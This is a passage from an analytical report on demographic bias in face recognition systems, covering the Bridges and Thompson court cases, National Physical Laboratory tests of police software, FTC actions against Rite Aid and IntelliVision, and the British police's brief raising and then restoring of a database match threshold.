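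Publication is of little use if the people who see the results can't act on them. Local Law 144 relies on applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, but the trained students often failed to find an audit within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate a low ratio, but the city has no central register of audits for it to consult. A federal agency that tests its own system is much better placed to act, since it can refuse to renew a contract, but it may not want to find fault with a system it has already bought. OMB could press agencies to be more critical, but Friedler and Selbst doubt its staff have the expertise to judge the substance of each test. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, so OMB can realistically check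 little more than whether they followed the required steps.

Tests have to be repeated both on a fixed schedule and whenever the software changes. A yearly audit under Local Law 144 can describe a model that the vendor replaced months ago. But if only a software change triggers a new test, a customer that doesn't update never has to retest. The AI Act has this second problem. Systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private company can keep using an old system indefinitely without complying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

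## The case that courts and enforcement agencies changed them

NIST could only recommend that customers test face recognition on the kind of images they would use, but a court can rule that a customer broke the law by not testing. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police force had breached its equality duty because it had never found out whether its software was biased by race or sex. By March 2023, the force had test results by demographic group from an independent laboratory.

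### The duty to find out

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. NEC's NeoFace software compared the faces of passers-by with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned about 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras on two of those occasions. He was not on a watchlist, but he argued that the system had recorded his face, and the police did not dispute this.

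A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, reasoning that nothing had suggested the software might discriminate when the trial began in April 2017. Klare and colleagues' results on similar products had been public for five years when the trial began.

The Court of Appeal took a stricter view of the law. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. The duty applies before and after a body adopts a policy, and the body can't delegate it. A body that lacks relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it. Parliament created the duty's forerunner in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism. A textbook quoted in the judgment describes the change as a move away from a "fault-based scheme",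 in which only those shown to have acted unlawfully were liable.

The judges accepted that there was no clear evidence that NEC's software was biased, but said that relying on this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information.

### Why the force's evidence fell short

A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts from the trial, of which 82 were correct matches and 208 were false. He classed 98% of the people in the correct matches and 98.5% of those in the false alerts as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. But the system immediately deleted the faces of people who didn't trigger an alert, so he could not know how many people from each group had walked past.

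The false positive identification rate can't be calculated without that number. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people from all other groups combined, but the officer's figures don't establish what share of passers-by those groups made up. If it was 1.5%, their rate was about the same as that of white north Europeans. At 0.5% it would be about three times as high, and at 6% about a quarter as high.

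The lower court had also been impressed that a person checked every match before the police acted on it. The Court of Appeal replied that people misidentify faces too, and that checking individual matches did not establish whether the force's software was biased.

NEC's secrecy did not excuse the force either. An NEC employee stated that the company's training data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a co-author of the 2012 mugshot study, gave evidence for Bridges that the force could not assess bias without those details. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable, but said it did not enable the force to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate. They also noted that the force had obtained NEC's statement only in response to the lawsuit.

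The police force did not need the training data, because a tester can measure a closed system's errors from the outside, as NIST does. Proof that the data were balanced would not have been enough, because the 2012 experiments had shown that error rates can differ between groups even when the training data are balanced.

The judges also found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. As the only remedy, the court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not order a test or say how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable, though it hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to check their software. South Wales Police did not appeal.

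### The 2023 test of NEC's software

In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for a test by demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory carried it out for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) does not mention Bridges, so the link to the judgment is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the laboratory tested the same company's software for the same force as in Bridges, and measured what the court said the force should have found out. *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks* (Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues) also reports that the police rely on the test to meet their equality duties.

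The judgment was probably not the only cause. In February 2020, before the judgment, the laboratory and the Met published an evaluation of the Met's earlier trials, and NIST's 2019 report had already drawn attention to differences in error rates between groups.

The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, with police cadets to cover ages below 18. In July and August 2022, the volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras among the crowds at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory later compared the recorded video with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory made this list nearly 20 times as large as any the police had used so that the test would produce enough false matches to compare groups.

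The test used about 4,000 passes to measure false matches. Another analysis added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and measured how often the system recognised them. The table gives the results at five thresholds, with the same face detection settings throughout. The last three columns show how many volunteers the system falsely matched at least once.

| Threshold | Correct recognition rate | Black volunteers falsely matched | Asian volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
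|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

At 0.56, the system falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers (20%) and 3 of the 170 white volunteers (about 2%). At 0.60, NEC's default, it made so few false matches that Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At 0.64, it made no false matches but missed about a fifth of the people it should have recognised.

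Mansfield called the system "equitable" at 0.60 and above, partly because any difference that was not statistically significant counted as equitable. Small tests rarely detect significant differences, so that rule makes an "equitable" result more likely. All six people falsely matched at 0.60 were Black or Asian, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. If ethnicity made no difference, the probability of this would be about 3% (0.55⁶). Grouping Black and Asian volunteers together after seeing the results overstates the evidence somewhat, but the test was too small to rule out a real difference at that threshold.

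Mansfield's estimates for a more typical watchlist were also higher for Black people than for white people. With 10,000 photographs, and demographic groups in proportion to the Met's arrests, the estimated false positive identification rate at a threshold of 0.60 was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, compared with below 1 in 10,000 for white men and women. The overall rate was about 1 in 6,000, which would produce about six false alerts in a crowd of 35,000, the laboratory's estimate for one day on Oxford Street.

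The system also recognised Black women less often than any other group. With slightly looser face detection settings, it recognised 83% of Black women at 0.60, compared with 88% to 91% for the other five groups of men and women. The p-value for this difference was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

The police and their critics drew different conclusions. Science & Technology in Policing reported that the differences were not statistically significant at some settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could mitigate by adjusting the settings. The group was right about race at thresholds below 0.60, but the laboratory found no significant difference between men and women.

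The test gave the police a reason to keep the threshold at 0.60 or higher, but it is not evidence that the lawsuit improved NEC's software. The version tested was already much more accurate than the one in the earlier trials, which had recognised 72% of people on the watchlist and falsely matched about 1 in 1,000 people who were not on it. NEC released a new version roughly every year anyway.

The laboratory reused the same volunteers' images in its later test of the national police database and for its March 2026 report on Corsight's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). If Bridges prompted the first test, a case about one force's software helped produce results by demographic group for three vendors.

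### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. That May, he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge against the Metropolitan Police.

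On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis*. Thompson and Carlo had argued that the Met's facial recognition policy still left officers too much discretion. The two judges disagreed because the policy set out who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras, which South Wales Police's rules had failed to do.

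The claimants did not argue that the Met had breached the equality duty. Oswald and colleagues note that the claimants did not challenge the laboratory's method either, and that the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, likewise observes that the challenge was framed narrowly and left significant questions unanswered. One is whether a single test, on volunteers filmed in 2022, is enough to meet a continuing duty. Bridges could win by pointing out that no test existed. A claimant relying on the duty now would probably have to show that the police's test was inadequate, which is harder.

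Thompson did get some results before the judgment. The Met paid him an undisclosed sum, and its September 2024 policy removed broad categories such as "victims" and "associates" from its watchlists, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The group credits the legal action for the new policy, which seems plausible because the policy came four months after the challenge began and about 18 months after the laboratory's report. After the judgment, Big Brother Watch said it would support Thompson's attempt to appeal.

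The equality duty does not require public bodies to collect every relevant statistic. In another 2026 case, the High Court rejected a claim that the duty obliged the government to carry out "statistical monitoring" of accommodation for LGBT+ asylum seekers (1 Crown Office Row, *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence of Equality Act*, 2026).

### The American cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured customer to sue. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 without reasonable safeguards. Staff followed, searched or expelled customers whom the system had wrongly matched to suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that, over five days, the system matched one photograph to customers more than 900 times, in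 over 130 shops from New York to Seattle.

Rite Aid had not asked either of its two vendors whether they had tested their systems for accuracy, although one vendor's terms disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. According to the complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, about 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Shops in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system.

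The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid would also have to test any automated biometric security system it later used and assess the risk of disproportionate effects by race, sex, age and disability, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*. Rite Aid will probably never run those tests, because it closed its last shops in 2025.

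The FTC's second case was against a software maker, the Californian company IntelliVision, which had advertised its software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and being trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for the claim of zero bias. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value*, IntelliVision had used only about 100,000 faces, and its software had different error rates for different groups in NIST's tests. NIST's public benchmark had given the FTC a way to check the company's advertising.

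The settlement bars IntelliVision from claiming that its software is unbiased unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reported. The final order lasts 20 years. But IntelliVision can comply without testing by group if it makes no such claims.

Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit concerned how police use facial recognition matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, for a watch theft he had not committed, after a search matched a blurry shop-camera image to his driving licence photograph. The ACLU helped him sue, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000.

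Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness's choice from a photo line-up held directly after one. The police must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and review past cases in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The settlement did not require the city to measure error rates by group, but it may protect people better than a test would, because the rule on arrests applies however accurate the software is.

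The outcomes differ considerably:

| Case | Testing by group | Limits on use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Probably prompted the 2023 test | Led to pressure for clearer rules on watchlists and locations | None |
| Thompson | None | Narrower watchlists, before the judgment | Undisclosed sum |
| Rite Aid | Only if it used such a system again | Five-year ban | None |
| IntelliVision | Only to support claims about bias | None | None |
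| Williams | None | New rules on arrests and line-ups | $300,000 |

### Why a duty to know changes the incentives

Bridges would have had difficulty winning an ordinary discrimination claim. He would have needed evidence that the software treated groups differently, but NEC kept its training data secret and the police deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert. Even his own expert could not say whether this product was biased. Under the equality duty, the missing information counted against the police, because they were responsible for getting it.

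Ordinary liability can even make it cheaper for a police force not to test its software. Suppose a test costs £200,000 and has an even chance of finding a difference in error rates between groups. Without a test, the force expects to pay £100,000 in claims. If it finds a difference and keeps using the software, it expects to pay £500,000, because claimants can prove that it knew. If it finds no difference, it still expects to pay £100,000.

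Cost without a test = £100,000

Expected cost with a test = £200,000 + (0.5 × £500,000) + (0.5 × £100,000) = £500,000

The force saves £400,000 by not testing. If it has a legal duty to know the error rates by demographic group, not testing also risks consequences such as a ruling that the force is acting unlawfully. Testing becomes the cheaper option once the expected cost of breaching the duty exceeds £400,000.

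The New York employers that paid for bias audits and then declined to post them may have been responding to a similar incentive. But ignorance does not always protect a company from ordinary liability. A court may decide that a careful user would have tested the system, and the FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to test as part of its unfair conduct. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

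### Slow cases and limited reach

The laboratory's report came nearly six years after South Wales Police first used the software in the trial. Williams waited more than four years for his settlement. The FTC acted against Rite Aid eleven years after the company began using face recognition and three years after it stopped. A vendor can release several new versions in that time, so a ruling may concern software that nobody sells any more.

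Most cases also depend on someone who knows what happened and can afford to sue. Rite Aid told its staff not to reveal the system to customers, so many people the system wrongly flagged would not have known why staff were following them. Under the equality duty, Bridges did not need to show that a false match had harmed him, but he did need support from the campaign group Liberty. Big Brother Watch backed Thompson and Carlo, and has been raising money from the public for an appeal.

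Lawsuits also tend to affect a system's users more than its makers. Bridges sued the police, not NEC, and the police could respond by choosing a stricter threshold without NEC changing its software. The equality duty applies to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so it would not normally cover a British shop that used face recognition as Rite Aid did.

The equality duty requires a public body to consider the evidence but leaves the decision to that body. The Court of Appeal confirmed that an authority that has rigorously considered the effects on equality may decide how much weight to give them. If a police force learned that its software falsely matched Black people more often, the duty would not by itself require the force to stop using the software, though the force could still face a discrimination claim.

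## The sceptical case: tests that were run and did not bind

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that the software that searches their national database of custody photographs was biased. It was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the submitted photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' national council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it restored the old threshold because searches were producing fewer leads.

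Sceptics of disaggregated evaluation argue that measuring error rates by group, or even publishing them, often changes little, because whoever runs the system can carry on as before. Some American evidence fits that view. Large differences persisted through years of NIST reports that named every vendor, and New York City's bias audits set no minimum ratio that systems had to meet. The British case is stronger evidence, because the police had an independent test, understood the result and could reduce the bias by changing one setting.

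### From the test to its publication

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They call this retrospective facial recognition because it takes place after the event. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* of the laboratory's test. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the photographs include large numbers of people whom police never charged.

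The Home Office had some warning of the problem. It updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 the government commissioned independent testing from the National Physical Laboratory, while working to increase the number of searches significantly.

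Much of what happened next came to light through internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) describes them. After the chiefs heard the laboratory's results, the council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of about 14,000. The council recorded that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex. It also recorded forces' complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and in October 2024 it reversed the change.

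The government published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. By then police had probably run about 350,000 more searches at the restored setting. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in April 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales had told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to adopt a rule that officers would search the database before closing an investigation. It is unclear whether the inspectors knew about the bias at that point.

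In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, said the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. She called that disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The government's summary said the Home Office and the police had acted on the findings, but left out the month in which the police had used a higher threshold and then dropped it.

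### What the laboratory measured

According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test reused photographs of 401 volunteers, including custody-style portraits and selfies, from the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by race and sex as before.

In 3,513 of the searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the volunteer first in 3,510 of these. Performance on this measure was almost identical for every group, so a tester who used no other would have reported no bias.

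The bias appeared in another 3,914 searches. For these, the laboratory removed the volunteer's own photograph from the database, so any match was false. The table shows the share of people in the database whom the software correctly found, then the false positive identification rate for each group.

| Threshold | Correctly found, all groups | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
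|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The laboratory chose a setting of 0.80 for its main comparison of false positives. At that setting, the rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Reporting by race alone would have been misleading, because the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

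Wilding and Boffey reported that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings, which matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. That multiple is imprecise because the white women's rate rests on very few false matches, perhaps only one. The Black women's rate is more reliable, and the laboratory's standard error puts the true figure probably between about 5% and 15%. At a threshold of 0.70, the multiple falls to about five but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57, so anyone who judged the system by the ratio alone would conclude that loosening the threshold had made it fairer.

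### What a higher threshold costs

On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the overall false positive identification rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, but the software missed 1.6 percentage points more of the people it should have found. At 0.90 it made no false matches but missed about 8% of those people. It missed 17% of Black men, compared with 1% of Asian men. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so the people it misses aren't all suspects.

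A false match harms someone in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same race and sex. The laboratory estimated the demographics of the people wrongly matched, assuming police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for, but 4% of the wrong faces ranked first with no threshold and 9% with a threshold of 0.70.

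That rise in their share can be misleading, because at 0.70 only 13% of searches with no right answer return anyone. The software would wrongly rank a Black woman first in about 1.2% of all searches with no right answer (0.13 × 9%), down from 4% with no threshold. For white men the figure would fall from 47% to about 3.8%. The threshold therefore removes about nine-tenths of the false matches to white men but only about seven-tenths of those to Black women.

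The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the government's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational threshold, if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use one in that range. At those thresholds, roughly one in ten or more searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database return somebody else.

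### Whether the lost leads were real

When police tried a higher threshold, three-quarters of the searches that used to return something returned nothing. Whether that was a serious loss depends on how many of the missing matches had been correct. Two invented cases, each covering 100 searches, fit the police figures equally well:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone who is in the database | 15 | 50 |
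| Low threshold: right person returned | 15 | 45 |
| Low threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 11 |
| High threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| High threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the number of searches that return a possible match falls from 56 to 14. With the higher threshold, police lose one real lead and avoid 41 false ones in case A. In case B, they lose 31 real leads and avoid only 11 false ones.

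Case A resembles the laboratory's results, in which a strict threshold lost few genuine matches. Case B would be expected if pictures from real crimes were so poor that even genuine matches scored low. To find out which case was closer to the truth, police would have had to follow up a sample of the matches they were losing and count how many were right. There is no public sign that they tried to do this in the month or so they had before the reversal.

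The reversal may therefore have been defensible, particularly if the lost leads concerned rapes and other serious crimes, which the Home Office emphasised in its reply. But the figure in the council's documents, the share of searches that produced a possible match, includes wrong matches as well as right ones. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and would probably not survive legal scrutiny. The Bridges judgment might not help a claimant much, though, because South Wales Police lost for failing to find out about bias, and the police in this case already knew about it.

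### Human review and a new algorithm

The official reply relies mainly on human review. A trained operator looks at the faces a search returns, and an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms. Police treat the result as intelligence that they must corroborate before acting. After the test, they reissued their training and guidance. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

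The laboratory excluded human review from the scope of its evaluation. There is reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors, because a search of 19 million photographs returns the faces that most resemble the suspect. The reviewer therefore has to reject close lookalikes, which is harder than rejecting random strangers.

The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm, which it said police could use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This is limited reassurance, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant difference in false positives with the old algorithm at a setting of 0.85, and police had already tried a stricter setting and abandoned it. A more accurate algorithm should miss fewer genuine matches at a strict setting, so police would have less reason to loosen it. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement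 to become operational in 2026, but in November 2026 it said forces could start to roll it out in 2027.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used these searches. The inspectors' findings, published in November 2026, weaken the argument from human review. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that officers sometimes placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough other checks. The inspectors also confirmed the algorithm's bias against ethnic minorities. It is still unknown how often a false match led officers to the wrong person.

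Poor record-keeping is one reason. Police did not always log their use of the software, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which put the people in them at risk of false matches.

Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026. About 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match, and somebody had to review those results. The 74% may include searches of other databases, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier 56%, but nothing in it suggests that police had gone back to a stricter threshold.

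### The planned law

On 4 November 2026 the government promised legislation. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), technologies that police use "must be rigorously and independently tested against bias or discrimination" by age, gender or race. A new watchdog would oversee forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to public consultation, extends the planned statute to other public bodies.

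Police forces have no common legal standard for accuracy. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said that police in England and Wales were "really just marking their own homework" (Biometric Update, *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*). A duty to test would help, particularly for software that forces buy themselves.

A duty to test would not have changed what happened in 2024, because the government commissioned a test without one. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, algorithms that the Home Office pays for must already be independently tested for bias. The police had no limit on how large a difference in error rates between groups they could accept, and apparently no obligation to tell the data protection regulator what they had learned.

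The government has not yet said whether the new law will contain either. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics in England and Wales. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but said they left open who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and which safeguards Parliament would write into the statute instead of leaving to a code of practice. When he wrote, on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill.

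The threat of an injunction could give a test result more influence than NIST's reports or the equality duty have had, but only if the statute or the code sets a standard specific enough for a police force to breach. If police forces only have to commission a test, a force could comply in full and then choose the same threshold that police chose in October 2024.

### Laboratory photographs and real searches

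Sceptics can also argue, as they can about NIST's tests, that error rates measured in a laboratory are wrong for real police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear. The laboratory retook pictures that were out of focus or showed closed eyes, and in the cropped pictures the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. It also marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures where the first result looked wrong. Stills from security cameras are often much worse. The volunteers' pictures all came from a single study, whereas a suspect's custody photograph may be many years old. The laboratory itself warned that police might need a different threshold for pictures of different quality.

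Custody photographs can be poor too. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found low-quality images in Police Scotland's records and warned that searches of the national database might be missing people whom police had already photographed. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that the reviewers described a "sizeable portion" of the images from 2019 to 2024 as unusable for these searches. The 2% in the headline may not count matches in the same way as the English figures, but it is far below a laboratory result in which the software found nearly everyone. The Scottish evidence makes case B, in which police were losing real leads, more plausible than the laboratory results alone do.

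For false matches, the laboratory's figures could be wrong in either direction. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives every face more potential lookalikes. If each comparison carried the same small, independent risk, the overall false positive identification rate of 0.2% at 0.85 would grow to about 19%:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^105 ≈ 0.19

The make-up of the database also matters. The test database had equal numbers of Black women and white men, but in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, white men outnumber Black women by 68 to 1. If the real database is similarly skewed, it contains far more potential lookalikes for white men than for Black women, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Dark or blurred pictures might widen it again.

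This argument casts doubt on the exact rates but gives no reason to think the bias disappears outside the laboratory. It also gives reason to distrust the Home Office's assurance that the replacement algorithm is "without bias", which also rests on a test. Police could settle much of the uncertainty by recording, for each group, how many possible matches turned out to be the right person, though this would require much better records than the inspectors found.

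### What the sceptic has to concede

Before the laboratory's test, police were using the same software, and no outsider could have said what harm its threshold did or to whom. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had found signs of the same problem, but the setting apparently stayed the same. The chiefs' council acted on the laboratory's results, but only for a month. The council's documents from that month then gave reporters proof that a less biased setting existed and that police had rejected it.

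The ICO demanded urgent answers from the Home Office, and the Home Office cited the importance of the bias when it asked for the inspection. None of this is known to have changed the threshold. But without the test, nobody could have contested the threshold. Anyone who wants police to use 0.85 instead of 0.80 can now say that, at least on good photographs, the change would lower the rate of genuine matches by 1.6 percentage points and the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%.

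## How far the evidence separates the explanations

Most of the pressures on face recognition companies arrived within three years of each other. *Gender Shades* came out in February 2018 and NIST's full report in December 2019. The halts to police sales and the Bridges judgment followed in the summer of 2020. If a company narrowed its gaps in 2021, it could have been responding to any of these, or the gaps could have narrowed because face recognition as a whole was improving fast.

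### General progress

The general-progress explanation is that companies were making their algorithms better for everyone, and the gaps between groups shrank as a side effect. The algorithms did improve, and they started improving before most of the pressure began. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), NIST found that search accuracy improved by a factor of 20 between 2014 and 2018. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025, errors fell by a factor of three on NIST's one-to-one test and by a factor of five in searches of a mugshot database.

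ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), published by a Washington think tank a month after NIST's report, made an early case for this view. It stressed NIST's finding of "undetectable" differences in some search algorithms. NIST's announcement had noted that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. But this compares different companies' algorithms at one point in time, so it doesn't show that making a particular algorithm more accurate will narrow its gaps. A company with good engineers and a large, varied training set might do well on both accuracy and equity.

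It also matters whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a system's error rate is 2% for men and 4% for women, and a new version halves both. The absolute gap falls from two percentage points to one, but the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men. General progress should shrink absolute gaps, but it may not change the ratio.

The ratios were still large in NIST's 2019 report, after the 20-fold improvement, and have stayed large since. In results from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found that the top-performing one-to-one algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or roughly 1 comparison in 50 against 1 in 15,000. That ratio is noisy because it compares the two extremes of 50 groups, some of them small. But across the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate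 for all West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans.

Brendan Klare, who led the 2012 mugshot study and is now chief scientist of a face recognition company, thinks such figures exaggerate the difference between racial groups. He told the federation that in practice the difference is a factor of about 1.5. The federation cites only a personal communication for this, so outsiders can't check it against NIST's numbers.

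### Why Cognitec's improvement fits both accounts

Biometric Update reported that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, older West African women, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. The fall alone doesn't show whether NIST's reporting or the publicity caused it.

Cognitec's false match rate for older West African women fell from about 630 times the overall rate to about 170 times. The simplest form of general progress, in which every error rate falls by the same proportion, can't explain this drop. NIST holds every algorithm to the same overall false match rate (0.003%), so an algorithm that had improved equally for everyone would reject fewer genuine matches, but its false match rates by group would stay about the same. This group therefore gained more than others did.

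General progress can also explain an uneven improvement. Suppose Cognitec enlarged its training set only to raise overall accuracy. If the 2018 version could barely tell elderly West African women apart, the extra photographs would help most with that group, and its error rate would fall fastest. The same would happen if Cognitec had read NIST's charts and set out to fix its worst group. Cognitec's statement that its upgrades reduced bias doesn't explain why it made them. The two measurements are also six years apart, so they can't show whether the improvement came before or after December 2019.

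### A better test

A fairer comparison would use algorithms with the same overall accuracy, some submitted before December 2019 and some after. If general progress explains the narrower gaps, the earlier and later algorithms should have similar gaps. If pressure made companies work on the gaps specifically, the later algorithms should have smaller ones.

NIST's public table for one-to-one algorithms has the columns this needs: the date of submission, a summary false non-match rate and several measures of the spread between groups. An analyst could fit an equation such as:

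log₁₀(gap) = a + b × log₁₀(FNMR) + c × after

Here "gap" is the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the geometric mean, FNMR is the false non-match rate, and "after" is 1 for algorithms submitted after December 2019 and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient b measures how gaps change with accuracy, and c measures how gaps differ between later and earlier algorithms of equal accuracy. If c were close to zero, general progress would be enough to explain any change in the gaps. If c were −0.3, later algorithms would have about half the gap of equally accurate earlier ones, since 10^−0.3 is about 0.5.

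No published study seems to have made this comparison, and the result would need careful interpretation. An algorithm that missed 1% of genuine matches might have been among the leaders in 2018 but well behind by 2024. The comparison would then set strong companies from one period against weaker ones from another, which may have had less money to spend on reducing gaps between groups. Comparing each vendor's later algorithms only with its own earlier ones would help. Developers of the earlier algorithms were also under some pressure, because NIST had been publishing results by group since 2017. Even a clearly negative c could not separate NIST's influence from that of the press, the courts or buyers, all of which grew stronger after 2019.

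### Successive versions from the same companies

The Federation of American Scientists has come closest to separating the explanations. It studied eight of the 12 companies behind the 20 best-performing one-to-one systems in NIST's table, choosing those that had submitted at least four versions. For each, it measured whether three ratios of false positive rates rose or fell over time: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35.

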